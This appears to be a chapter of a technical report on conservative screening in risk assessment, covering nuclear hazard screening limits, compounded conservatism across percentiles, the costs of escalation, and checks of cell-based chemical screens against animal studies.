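The contributions add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Fiely and colleagues give a total of 6.15 × 10⁻⁸, but the outcome is the same. The limit for an older plant is 10⁻⁶, about 15 times higher than the estimate, so its analysts can stop here. Gaussa, Kuhns and Fiely (2026) confirm in conference slides that analysts generally drop meteorites at this step for older plants. For a newer plant, the limit is 10⁻⁸, and the estimate is more than six times that.

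The calculation is conservative in places but not bounding. A wind of 100 miles an hour is a pessimistic threshold, because newer plants can probably withstand more. But the calculation also assumes that meteorites arrive at an average speed and the most likely angle, and that they always land on rock, which leaves out tsunamis. Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that a damage radius of 1,350 kilometres may be optimistic for objects wider than 1.5 kilometres, which would cause a global catastrophe. If every impact of that size damaged the core, wherever it landed, the total would rise to nearly 8 × 10⁻⁷. An older plant would still pass, but a newer one would exceed its limit by a factor of more than 70.

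The next step would be a less conservative analysis, in which an engineer replaces the 100-mile-an-hour threshold with the wind speed that the plant can withstand. The damage radius would shrink, and the risk would fall with the square of the radius. But halving every radius in the table would still leave a total of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is too high. Fiely and colleagues also expect, from experience with other hazards, that a more accurate wind speed would not be enough.

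The two-part test may be easier to pass. Scaled down for a newer plant, it requires a hazard frequency below 10⁻⁷ and a conditional core damage probability below 0.1. The strikes in the table already meet the frequency requirement. The worked example assumes that every strike damages the core, but if engineers could show that more than nine out of ten would not, they could screen out meteorites.

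The last step is a full probabilistic model. Analysts would estimate how likely a strike of each severity is to disable particular equipment, then trace the accidents that could follow, including how operators would respond. Fiely and colleagues warn that the complexity grows quickly as analysts remove more of the pessimistic assumptions.

Golovchuk and Van Opstal dismissed meteorites with far less work. They considered only objects at least 100 metres across, roughly the size needed to make a crater. They cited the 2013 explosion of a meteor about 20 metres across over Chelyabinsk, Russia, which broke windows and brought down the roof of an old factory, as evidence that smaller objects do little harm. They assumed that a 100-metre impact happens less than once in 5,200 years and that its blast causes moderate damage up to 24.8 kilometres away. Putting those figures into the formula above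 gives a frequency below 10⁻⁹ a year.

This is more than 60 times lower than the Westinghouse estimate. Leaving out objects under 100 metres explains only a small part of the gap, since it would reduce the Westinghouse figure to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the gap comes from the damage radius. Golovchuk and Van Opstal use a single radius of 24.8 kilometres, whereas Fiely and colleagues use between 50 and 1,350 kilometres for objects of this size. The choice of radius doesn't change the Belgian result, because both estimates are far below the Belgian frequency limit of 10⁻⁶. If the limit were 10⁻⁸, only the Belgian estimate would meet it.

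### Why the limit depends on the plant

The usual screening limit of 10⁻⁶ a year makes sense only for a plant whose total risk is much higher. Suppose the model of a new design gives a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year. An analyst could drop a hazard that contributes 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, nine times the modelled total, and the model would then cover only a tenth of the plant's risk.

Fiely and colleagues explain the usual screening limit of 10⁻⁶ as 1% of 10⁻⁴. The NRC allows operators to make certain voluntary changes to a plant if its core damage frequency is no higher than about 10⁻⁴. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many guidance documents gave screening limits without reasons, including one from the IAEA that allowed 10% for certain combinations of hazards.

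According to Fiely and colleagues, the NRC requires analysts to adjust the limit to the plant's baseline risk (Regulatory Guide 1.200). They interpret this as a limit of 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events, meaning accidents that begin with failures inside the plant. For a newer reactor with an internal-event frequency of about 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 10⁻⁸. The AP1000's reported frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁷, so a strict 1% would be 4 × 10⁻⁹. EPRI also cautions that its limits suit the reactors operating in about 2015 and may need adjusting for newer designs.

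Fiely and colleagues object that the adjustment penalises safer plants. A meteorite is no more likely to hit a new plant than an old one, yet the new plant needs more analysis because it is safer, and they see no measurable benefit to the public. Their objection deserves an answer, even though Westinghouse would save work under a looser limit.

The limit that triggers detailed analysis depends on the purpose of the screen. If regulators only want to find hazards that seriously threaten the public, they can use the same limit for every plant, because a given frequency of core damage is no more tolerable at an old plant than at a new one. If engineers want to know a plant's total risk and what causes most of it, they need a limit relative to that total. For example, leaving a hazard with a core damage frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year out of the AP1000's model would omit a risk more than twice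 as large as the reported risk from internal events.

The objection is stronger against the 1% figure, which comes from comparing 10⁻⁶ with the highest risk the NRC accepts for such changes, not with the risk of a typical older plant. If an older plant has an internal-event frequency of 10⁻⁵, its limit of 10⁻⁶ is 10% of that frequency. Allowing the newer plant 10% as well would give it a limit of 10⁻⁷, and meteorites would pass.

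Fiely and colleagues suggest three other remedies. One is to set the limit at 1% of the risk from all hazards. For the AP1000, that total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, mostly from fires and an allowance for earthquakes, so the limit would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The risk from meteorites would still be three times the limit.

The engineers also propose to stop refining estimates for events that would destroy any plant, however robust, because further analysis can't improve the design and the surrounding area would be devastated anyway. This is reasonable for a direct hit by a large object. But much of the meteorite risk comes from places where the blast wind would be little more than 100 miles an hour. They say newer plants can probably withstand stronger winds than that, so the design matters there.

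Finally, they propose leaving out events that would devastate a continent or the whole world. Excluding meteorites wider than 1.5 kilometres would remove 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ from the total in the table, leaving 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, still nearly six times the limit. But it would settle whether to count every such impact as core damage.

### Cliff edges and uncertain estimates

A *cliff edge* is a point at which a small change in a hazard causes a large jump in its consequences. For example, water just below the top of a flood wall may do no harm, but slightly higher water could disable pumps and electrical equipment at the same time. EPRI calls for a lower screening limit when a hazard is near a cliff edge. Golovchuk and Van Opstal normally drop a hazard that occurs less than 10⁻⁶ times a year, but near a cliff edge, or if someone has identified a possible weakness in the design, they drop it only if it occurs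 less than 10⁻⁷ times a year.

The extra factor of ten allows for mistakes about where the edge is. Suppose, for illustration, that floods become ten times rarer with each extra metre of height. If the wall is a metre lower than the analyst thinks, water will come over it ten times as often as the calculation predicts. If the estimated frequency of overtopping were just under 10⁻⁷, the true frequency would be just under 10⁻⁶, still within the ordinary limit. The same mistake would matter less where damage increases gradually with depth.

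Golovchuk and Van Opstal judge how far a result may exceed a limit by how conservative the analysis behind it is. For example, they dropped lightning because their core damage estimates for it were below or around the limit of 10⁻⁷. This flexibility is sensible if the conservatism is well understood, but it could also let an analyst excuse an inconvenient result.

The Nuclear Energy Agency found that, with few exceptions, screening guidance ignored uncertainty. The choice of statistic alone can decide whether a hazard passes. Suppose that an analyst's median estimate of a hazard's core damage frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the 95th percentile is ten times higher. If the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, then

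mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.4

The mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The hazard therefore meets a limit of 10⁻⁶ only if the analyst uses the median. Drouin and colleagues specify the mean in most of their numerical examples. Germany's nuclear standard for earthquakes uses the median, and its nuclear standard for floods doesn't specify which to use.

Historical records can't support very low estimates on their own. For solar flares larger than any on record, which could damage a plant's control systems as well as cut its outside power, Fiely and colleagues have 400 years of observations without a single case. They estimate the frequency as half an event divided by the length of the record:

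0.5 ÷ 400 years = 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year

Astronomers would need 50 million years of records without such a flare to get down to 10⁻⁸ a year this way. A lower figure has to come from physics, or from showing that the plant would probably survive. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests looking for physical maximums, such as the most rain the atmosphere can hold.

Sometimes a screening result depends on a number supported by little evidence. Golovchuk and Van Opstal estimated that an extreme solar storm hits the Earth once in 150 years, then multiplied that frequency by 0.1 to account for the chance that it would severely affect the Belgian plants. They based the 0.1 on engineering judgement and said it could be refined. The resulting core damage frequency was around 10⁻⁷, their limit. Without the factor it would have been ten times higher, so the decision to screen out solar storms depends heavily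 on that judgement. An assumption with this little support should trigger detailed analysis, unless the hazard could be screened out without it.

### Adding up what was dropped

Many small risks can add up to a large one. In a fire assessment, analysts divide a plant into compartments, and under the limits above they can drop any compartment with a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁷. Suppose 30 compartments each have a frequency of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷. Analysts can drop every one of them, but together they contribute 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the plant's total core damage frequency from fires is 10⁻⁵, the analysts have dropped 27% of it.

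Drouin and colleagues allow 5%, which here is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The analyst can drop five compartments and must either keep the other 25 or study them more closely. If closer study brought the average for all 30 below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the analyst could drop them all.

The cap on the total also stops an analyst from cheating by dividing an accident with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ into ten variants of 5 × 10⁻⁸ each and dropping them all. For accident sequences, Drouin and colleagues require each dropped sequence to contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency from its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together to contribute less than 5%. If the total is too high, the analyst must lower the limit for individual sequences.

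The NRC goes further in the fire section of Regulatory Guide 1.200, where analysts who drop a compartment on numerical grounds stop refining its risk estimate but still include it in the plant's total fire risk. They cannot include a compartment they dropped on qualitative grounds, because they never calculated a figure for it. However, they consider every compartment again when they look at fires that spread from one to another.

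Hazards that have been screened out can also make each other worse, so clearing a hazard on its own doesn't cover its combinations with others. In *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (2026), Choi, Itoi and colleagues give the example of a chemical release near a plant. It may be screened out on its own, but during another emergency it could hamper the operators and keep people from reaching the site.

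There are too many combinations of hazards to study them all in detail. A list of 68 hazards contains 2,278 pairs. In their preliminary work for Japanese plants, Choi and colleagues kept 25 hazards, including some that might matter only in combination, and sorted them into 16 groups. This reduced the number of pairs from 300 to 120, not counting combinations within a group. They first quantify a combination by assuming that it leads directly to core damage. They then analyze in more detail how equipment and operators would respond, but only for the combinations that remain.

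### When a clearance lapses

An analyst screens out a hazard based on the plant, its surroundings and the data available at the time, any of which can change. The change may be temporary, as when workers move a tornado barrier, or permanent, as when a chemical factory opens nearby. EPRI recommends checking for new information about hazards every year and screening again if the information changes a hazard's expected frequency or intensity. New climate projections and revised engineering standards can also require a new screening.

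When an operator proposes a change to the plant, Drouin and colleagues have the analyst identify the equipment and activities it would affect. If the reasons for dropping a hazard depended on any of that equipment or those activities, the analyst must screen the hazard again or model it in detail.

If the screening limit is a percentage of baseline risk, a hazard can lose its clearance when the plant becomes safer. Suppose that engineers cut a plant's internal-event frequency from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. With a limit of 1%, the threshold falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, and a hazard that passed at 5 × 10⁻⁸ now fails, although nothing about it has changed. Fiely and colleagues want a limit that doesn't change with every revision of the model. Fixing the limit for a set period would save work, provided that analysts still checked it after a large change in the plant's risk.

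Detailed analysis of one hazard may also cast doubt on an earlier decision about another. Choi and colleagues say that analysts may then have to return to an earlier stage, but they leave the procedure for doing so to future work.

### The rule as an algorithm

These triggers combine into a single procedure. For each item x, let U(x) be the screen's estimate, D the screen's domain of applicability and L the limit.

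1. Set L in proportion to the plant's baseline risk, and no higher than the fixed limit. Near a cliff edge, divide L by ten.
2. If x lies outside D, escalate it.
3. If U(x) is low because of an assumption that lacks support, escalate x.
4. If U(x) is not below L, escalate x.
5. Add up the estimates for all the items that remain. While the total is above the cumulative allowance, escalate the item with the largest estimate and subtract it from the total.
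6. Clear the remaining items and record the reasons for each clearance.
7. If a change in the plant, its surroundings, the data or the baseline risk undermines those reasons, return the item to step 1.

The analyst checks the domain and the assumptions before comparing the estimate with the limit because a low estimate means little if the screen doesn't apply to the case. In step 5, escalating the largest estimates first keeps the number of escalations as small as possible. An escalated item goes to the next tier, which need not be a full model, and the analyst applies the same checks to the new estimate.

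The procedure works only if someone verifies the information behind it. The American standard requires analysts to walk through the plant and its surroundings to confirm their grounds for screening out a hazard. Step 7 also depends on good records, because an engineer who later moves a barrier must be able to find out that a screening decision relied on it.

### Alternatives to a fuller model

An operator whose hazard fails the screen can sometimes narrow the proposal that prompted the analysis instead of building a fuller model. Suppose an operator wants to change some equipment but has no model of accidents during shutdown. Drouin and colleagues suggest restricting the change so that it doesn't affect anything the plant would use to control such an accident. The risk during shutdown then stays the same, so the operator doesn't need to calculate it. Operators whose model leaves out fires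 can restrict a change in the same way.

The pessimistic estimate may also be good enough for a hazard that is too large to drop from the model. Such a hazard can still be too small to affect a particular decision if the plant's total risk, including the pessimistic estimate, stays well below the acceptance guideline. Drouin and colleagues expect a more convincing argument when the total is closer to the guideline. If the hazard could affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a modelling standard for it, the operator must either build a model of the hazard or narrow the proposal.

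For some hazards, EPRI accepts a deterministic analysis, such as an evaluation against the plant's design basis, instead of a full probabilistic model. Engineers check whether the plant can withstand a specified severity, such as a certain wind speed or flood level. Drouin and colleagues also describe compensatory measures and performance monitoring as options for operators. An operator may also do better to change the design than to refine the estimate, as with NASA's satellites.

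## How pessimistic should a screen be?

Most screening estimates combine several uncertain numbers. An analyst who picks a cautious value for each one can end up with a result far more cautious than intended, an effect risk analysts call *compounded conservatism*. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors double each one, they overstate the risk by a factor of 32. The Safety Case Forum warns British nuclear analysts that three inputs, each ten times too high, give a radiation dose 1,000 times too high.

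### How percentiles compound

Suppose that a risk is the product of three independent quantities, such as the amount of a pollutant that a factory releases, the fraction that people take in and the harm per unit of dose. Let each follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1, so that its true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 0.37 and 2.7. To be cautious, an analyst sets each quantity at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale:

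e^1.645 ≈ 5.2

Multiplying the three together gives

U = e^(3 × 1.645) ≈ 139

so the screen's estimate is 139 times the median risk.

The analyst may believe that this is the 95th percentile of the risk, but the real 95th percentile is much lower. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. The logarithm of the risk therefore has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. Its 95th percentile corresponds to a risk of

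e^(1.645 × √3) ≈ 17

times the median. The screen overshoots this by a factor of eight. It lies 3 × 1.645 ÷ √3 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is the 99.8th percentile, so the true risk exceeds the estimate about once in 460 times rather than once in 20.

In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), the risk analyst Adam Finkel gives the same percentile and uses it to correct an error by some critics of cautious assessment. They multiplied the 5% chances together, which for five inputs gives a 1 in 3 million chance that the estimate is too low. But that counts only the cases in which all five inputs exceed their 95th percentiles. The estimate is also too low if one input is far above its 95th percentile and the others are only moderately high. For five equally uncertain lognormal inputs, the correct chance is about 1 in 8,500. Finkel compares the critics' figure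 for five inputs with his own for three, which exaggerates their error.

The 99.8th percentile applies however wide the three distributions are, provided that they are equally wide. In general, if z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen percentile and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the log standard deviations of the inputs, the screen lies

z × (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

standard deviations above the median. If one input dominates, with log standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, three 95th percentiles give only the 99th percentile of the risk. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, treats the same lognormal case and concludes that the effect depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen for them.

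### When errors move together

The calculation changes if the inputs aren't independent. If all three always rise and fall together, the log standard deviation of their product is 3 instead of 1.73, and its 95th percentile is 139 times the median. The screen is then at the 95th percentile, as the analyst intended. If each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile is 56 times the median and the screen is at about the 98th percentile.

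A single oversight can cause shared errors. In Finkel's example, an assessor overlooks an indirect route of exposure and so underestimates both the concentration of a chemical that reaches people and the number of people exposed.

Nuclear analysts face a similar problem when they estimate the reliability of several identical parts from one set of data, because an error in the data affects the estimate for every part. Drouin and colleagues devote an appendix to this *state-of-knowledge correlation*. Suppose two identical valves have the same uncertain failure probability, with a log standard deviation of 1. Even if the failures themselves are independent, the mean probability that both valves fail is e¹, or about 2.7, times the square of the mean probability that one fails.

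High percentiles can also understate a total. Suppose that two independent hazards each have a 4% chance of causing a loss. For each one, the loss at the 95th percentile is zero, because 96% of the time nothing happens. An analyst who adds the two percentiles gets zero. But the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.96² = 7.8%

so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is above zero. With ten such hazards, the chance of at least one loss is 34%. A cap on the total risk of screened-out items therefore has to use expected values, since adding percentiles could give a total of zero however many hazards the analyst had dropped.

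### Compounding in real assessments

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argue that EPA's guidance for the programme contradicted the agency's own aims. EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of potentially exposed people should face a cancer risk above the clean-up goal. But its guidance had assessors combine so many cautious assumptions that, they argue, the resulting clean-ups would protect people far more than that limit required. In the three-factor example, if the distributions describe differences between people, only 0.2% of them would face a risk above the goal.

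Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposes two measures of the effect. The first is the screen's estimate divided by the value at the intended percentile of the full distribution, which in the example is 139 ÷ 17, or about 8. The second is the percentile that the screen's estimate actually reaches. Cullen applied both measures to five published simulation studies and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and less noticeably in others. That is a reason not to divide every screening result by a standard correction factor.

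A British nuclear operator mentioned by the Safety Case Forum routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate doses. For doses from material inside the body, the worst case was about 200 times the best estimate. Reviewers found many pessimistic assumptions in the best estimates too, and judged those estimates conservative enough for a safety case.

*Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (Jamali, 2015) calculated the consequences of an accident at a fictitious nuclear facility and also found a large gap between the true 95th percentile and the result of setting every input to its upper bound. It recommends using the mean of each uncertain input, because the mean of a lognormal distribution moves to a higher percentile as the uncertainty grows. The Safety Case Forum recommends a more cautious mixture, typically with two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the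 rest at their means.

The table shows the results of these recipes for independent inputs, each with a log standard deviation of 1. Each result is a multiple of the median risk, followed by its true percentile.

| How the analyst sets the inputs | Three inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All at the 95th percentile | 139 (99.8th) | 14 million (99.99999th) |
| Two at the 95th percentile, the rest at their means | 44 (98.6th) | 1,500 (98.9th) |
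| One at the 95th percentile, the rest at their means | 14 (94th) | 470 (97th) |
| All at their means | 4.5 (81st) | 150 (94th) |
| True 95th percentile of the risk | 17 | 180 |

The Forum's mixture is close to the 99th percentile in both columns. Setting every input at its 95th percentile overestimates the true 95th percentile of the result by a factor of 8 with three inputs and by a factor of more than 70,000 with ten.

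### What each trigger costs

The right percentile depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let c₁ be the cost of screening one case, c₂ the cost of a detailed analysis and p the share of cases that the screen escalates. The average cost per case is then

c₁ + p·c₂

Analysing every case in detail costs c₂ per case, so the screen saves money only if

p < 1 − c₁/c₂

If a screen takes one day and a detailed analysis takes 20, the screen saves time as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of cases. If the screen takes ten days, the limit falls to 50%. A very pessimistic screen can therefore still save time, though it may not save much. For example, a one-day screen that escalates 90% of cases reduces the average time per case from 20 days to 19. A screen that escalated everything, such as a test that every new AI model failed, would only add work.

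The formula assumes that all detailed analyses take the same effort. In practice, the cases the screen clears may be simple ones that would have been quick to analyse anyway, so skipping those analyses may save little work.

So far the formula leaves out missed hazards. Let m be the share of all cases that the screen wrongly clears, and H the harm from each one that a detailed analysis would have prevented. The expected cost per case becomes

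c₁ + p·c₂ + m·H

A more pessimistic screen raises p and lowers m. Suppose, using invented numbers, an agency has 1,000 chemicals to assess. A screen costs $1,000, a detailed analysis costs $100,000, and a missed hazard causes $10 million of harm. Each chemical's risk is as uncertain as in the three-factor example, so its chance of exceeding the legal limit depends on how far its median risk lies below that limit.

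| Median risk as a share of the limit | Number of chemicals | Chance that the true risk exceeds the limit | Expected number above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 50 | 26% | 13 |
| 1/10 | 100 | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 1/30 | 150 | 2.5% | 3.7 |
| 1/100 | 300 | 0.39% | 1.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 400 | 0.003% | 0.01 |

The screen multiplies each median by a fixed number and escalates every chemical whose result is above the limit. The agency could use any of four multipliers from the earlier table.

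| Multiplier | Chemicals escalated | Expected missed hazards | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (all inputs at their means) | 50 | 14 | $147 million |
| 17 (true 95th percentile) | 150 | 4.9 | $65 million |
| 44 (two inputs at the 95th percentile, one at its mean) | 300 | 1.2 | $43 million |
| 139 (all inputs at the 95th percentile) | 600 | 0.01 | $61 million |

Analysing every chemical in detail would cost $100 million. The screen with a multiplier of 44 is the cheapest of the four. The most pessimistic screen costs $18 million more, mostly because of needless escalations, but is still much cheaper than having no screen. The least pessimistic screen is worse than having none.

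In general, escalating a chemical is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the analysis, which requires the chance of a hazard to exceed c₂/H. In this example c₂/H is 1%, so the screen should ideally use the 99th percentile of each chemical's risk. If a missed hazard caused $100 million of harm instead, the ideal would be the 99.9th percentile, and the multiplier of 139 would be the cheapest of the four. At $1 million, the multiplier of 4.5 would be the cheapest by a small margin.

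Finkel similarly argues that choosing the 95th percentile as a single estimate amounts to judging an underestimate to be 19 times as bad as an overestimate, while choosing the median treats the two errors as equally bad. On this view, a best estimate involves a value judgement just as a cautious one does. An agency that refuses to put a price on harm still implies one through its choice of trigger. In the example, raising the multiplier from 44 to 139 costs $30 million and catches 1.2 more hazards, or about $25 million for each additional hazard.

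### The case against excess pessimism

An overcautious assessment can lead to unnecessary safety equipment as well as unnecessary analysis. The Safety Case Forum describes a nuclear site where analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When staff tested the interlock with real fuel, the door opened because the radiation was too weak to trip the detector.

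Another design created a possible hazard. Engineers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The coils overcooled the liquid, so the operators took two out of use. A later safety review found that a disused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when someone brought the coil back into service. The operator withdrew the instruction for returning coils to service before anyone received an unusual dose.

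Excess pessimism about accidents can also delay the dismantling of a dangerous old plant, or lead to extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to more radiation. The Forum notes that an overcautious analysis may hide important safety issues. If analysts use pessimistic values in some parts of a risk model and best estimates in others, they may misjudge which risks are highest.

A pessimistic baseline can make a large relative increase in risk look small. Suppose a backup pump fails one time in 100, but the model uses one time in ten. When maintenance takes the pump out of service, its failure probability becomes 1. The risk from accidents that happen only if the pump fails then rises a hundredfold, but the model shows a tenfold rise. If the operator limits maintenance time according to the relative increase in risk, the pump could stay out of service ten times as long under the pessimistic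 assumption.

Nichols and Zeckhauser are most concerned that overestimating risks can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the estimates may ban the safer substance. If A and B are competing pesticides, the ban will also increase the use of A.

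Applying the same cautious rule to every substance can overestimate risk more for some than for others. If assessors always use the most sensitive animal species tested, they will tend to overestimate risk more for a substance tested on many species than for one tested on few. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, decision analysts tried two options for each of three assumptions and got estimates that differed by up to a factor of 35,000. An agency that always took the most cautious option would report the top of that range, while its estimate for a better-understood substance might be close to the truth.

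Their main historical example is EPA's 1985 decision to tighten its limit on lead in petrol, which the agency estimated would spare 150,000 children potentially hazardous blood lead levels. Critics objected that the change might increase exposure to benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, whereas the lead analysis counted only effects documented near current levels. Even so, the benzene risk looked small beside the lead risk, and further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions. Agencies treated the two risks very differently, but this didn't change the decision.

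Nichols and Zeckhauser propose that regulators use the expected value of the risk. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 2 in 100,000. A regulator who wants extra protection against cancer can then spend more to prevent each case, without exaggerating the number of cases.

Their objection is weaker when the estimate serves only as a screen, because a detailed analysis then corrects the exaggeration. An exaggerated score can still matter if the agency has too few specialists to analyse every escalated case and analyses the highest scores first, or if it starts to regulate based on the screening figures.

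*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* is a National Academies appendix in which one member of a divided expert committee defended cautious assumptions. It reports that the members disagreed about whether EPA should choose its standard assumptions partly for their caution, but all agreed that screening analyses have to be conservative.

### Finkel's reply

Finkel agrees with the critics that uneven pessimism can mislead regulators, who might unknowingly compare an estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with one that has a 1 in 10 chance. He also accepts their point that cautious rules can discourage research, because a company has little reason to pay for another animal test if the regulator will always use the most alarming result.

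His main reply is that many standard assumptions are less conservative than critics suppose. For example, EPA usually assumed that cancer risk at low doses was proportional to dose, which many scientists described as the most cautious plausible model. But for vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, extrapolating from high-dose animal tests gave one-ninth the potency estimated from low-dose tests. At high doses the animals' enzymes could not convert any more of the chemical into its harmful form, so the risk levelled off.

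Choosing the most sensitive test animal is less cautious than it sounds, because EPA rarely had data on more than male and female rats and mice, and people may be more sensitive than any of these. Assessors also assumed that everyone was equally susceptible, although Finkel cites tentative evidence that 5% of people are about 25 times more susceptible to cancer than average and 1% about 100 times. If those figures are right, then even if the test animals were more sensitive than 95% of people, the most susceptible 1% would face at least four times the assessed risk.

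Some risks were missing from the calculations. Assessors normally added up the risks from separate exposures, but asbestos workers who smoked had a cancer rate more than three times higher than such a sum would predict. For some contaminants in tap water, people may take in more by breathing vapour in the shower than by drinking. Cautious inputs can make up for such omissions, so replacing a cautious input with a realistic value may make the total less accurate.

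The best overall check that Finkel cites compared cancer potencies from animal tests with potencies from studies of people for 23 substances. The two agreed on average, with large errors in both directions. This is evidence that animal tests don't generally exaggerate potency, but Finkel acknowledges that critics could object to the sample. It left out chemicals that cause cancer in animals but have shown no sign of doing so in people, and those are the chemicals whose potency animal tests would exaggerate most.

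Finkel also questions whether a cautious estimate is as far above the mean as critics suggest. He considers three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction (a log standard deviation of about 2.3). The 95th percentile of their product is about 700 times the median, but the mean is about 2,800 times the median because rare, very high values raise the average. A regulator who used the true 95th percentile would therefore underestimate the expected risk by a factor of four. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of the three inputs would still overestimate the expected risk by a factor of about 30.

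The National Academies appendix, which builds on Finkel's work, goes further and argues that under wide enough uncertainty, each additional cautious input makes the result less conservative relative to the mean. This is true only if each input's 95th percentile is below its mean. For a lognormal input, that requires a log standard deviation above 3.3, which puts the 95th percentile more than 200 times above the median. With a log standard deviation of 1, each input set at its 95th percentile makes the estimate about three times as conservative relative to the mean.

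All of these percentiles depend on how well analysts know their own uncertainty. Finkel points out that new measurements of even physical constants, such as the speed of light, have tended to fall outside the error bounds scientists had put on earlier ones. If the log standard deviation of each input in the three-factor example were 1.5 instead of 1, the screen's estimate of 139 times the median would be at the 97th percentile, and the true risk would exceed it about once in 35 times instead of once in 460.

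## How have conservative screens performed when checked, and in accidents?

Analysts can misjudge their own uncertainty, so the best way to learn how often a screen underestimates risk is to compare its results with more reliable ones. Toxicologists can do this on a large scale because regulators already hold animal studies of hundreds of chemicals. Engineers rarely have a comparable set of data, and much of what they know about failed screens comes from accident investigations. These can show how a screen fails but not how often, because they leave out operations that end safely, such as flights that land without incident.

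### Testing chemicals on cells

A long-term animal study takes months or years, but laboratory robots can expose cells to a chemical at many concentrations within days and record the lowest concentration at which anything changes. The change, such as an enzyme slowing down or a gene switching on, need not be harmful. Assessors who use this screen assume that a dose too low to disturb any of these processes is also too low to make an animal ill. EPA's ToxCast programme has data on nearly 1,400 such responses per chemical, according to *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* (Beal, Gagne and colleagues, 2021).

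To compare a cell test with an animal study, toxicologists have to convert a concentration into a dose. *IVIVE*, a review of the methods, describes a simple model that uses the rate at which the liver and kidneys remove a chemical and the share of it that binds to proteins in the blood. The model predicts the steady blood concentration that a constant daily dose would produce. Then

equivalent dose = active concentration ÷ blood concentration per unit of dose

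Suppose, with invented numbers, that cells respond at 3 micromolar and that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram gives a typical person a blood concentration of 1.5 micromolar. The equivalent dose is then 2 milligrams per kilogram. In someone who clears the chemical slowly, the same daily dose might produce 6 micromolar, which lowers the equivalent dose to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Basing the calculation on people who clear the chemical slowly therefore makes the screen more cautious.

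Paul Friedman, Gagne and colleagues (2020), in *Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate*, made this calculation for 448 chemicals, using first the median blood concentration and then the more cautious 95th percentile. They compared the results with each chemical's *point of departure*, the dose from animal studies that regulators start from when they set a limit. The 95th-percentile result was below the animal value for 89% of the chemicals.

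For the other 48 chemicals, the cell tests gave the less cautious value, though the two values were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Organophosphate and carbamate insecticides, which also needed a separate limit under the threshold of toxicological concern, were overrepresented among these 48. One likely reason is that many organophosphates become highly toxic only after the liver converts them into another substance, and most cell tests use cells that do little of this conversion.

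Assessors can exclude a recognisable family of chemicals from the screen, but they still have to account for the remaining misses, even small ones. Suppose an assessor clears a chemical if people's exposure is at least 100 times below the cell-based value. If that value is ten times the animal value, the assessor could clear exposures up to a tenth of the animal value, whereas a full assessment with the same safety factor would allow only a hundredth.

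Health Canada's *Bioactivity Exposure Ratio* (2021) checked the method against the department's own past assessments. The cell-based value was below the lowest animal value in the assessment for 43 of 46 chemicals. Health Canada takes this and similar studies as evidence that the cell-based value would protect people at least as well as the traditional one, but that does not hold for the other three chemicals. Even if the 46 were a random sample, three misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 16%, at 95% confidence.

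Some of the misses may be errors in the animal studies. In slides on the variability of such studies, Paul Friedman (2020) estimates that known differences between them explain only 55–73% of the variation in their results. A model predicting a new result would have a 95% prediction interval at least 58-fold wide, and up to 284-fold for some kinds of study. If a 58-fold interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a prediction of 10 milligrams per kilogram per day is consistent with results from about 1.3 to 76.

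Most of the 48 exceptions fall within that range, so repeating the animal study might have reversed some of them. The same variability could also hide misses among the 400 apparent successes, because a cell-based value slightly below one animal result might be above the next. The 89% is therefore the share of chemicals whose cell-based value was below the animal value in this comparison, and the share for which the screen is truly protective could be higher or lower.

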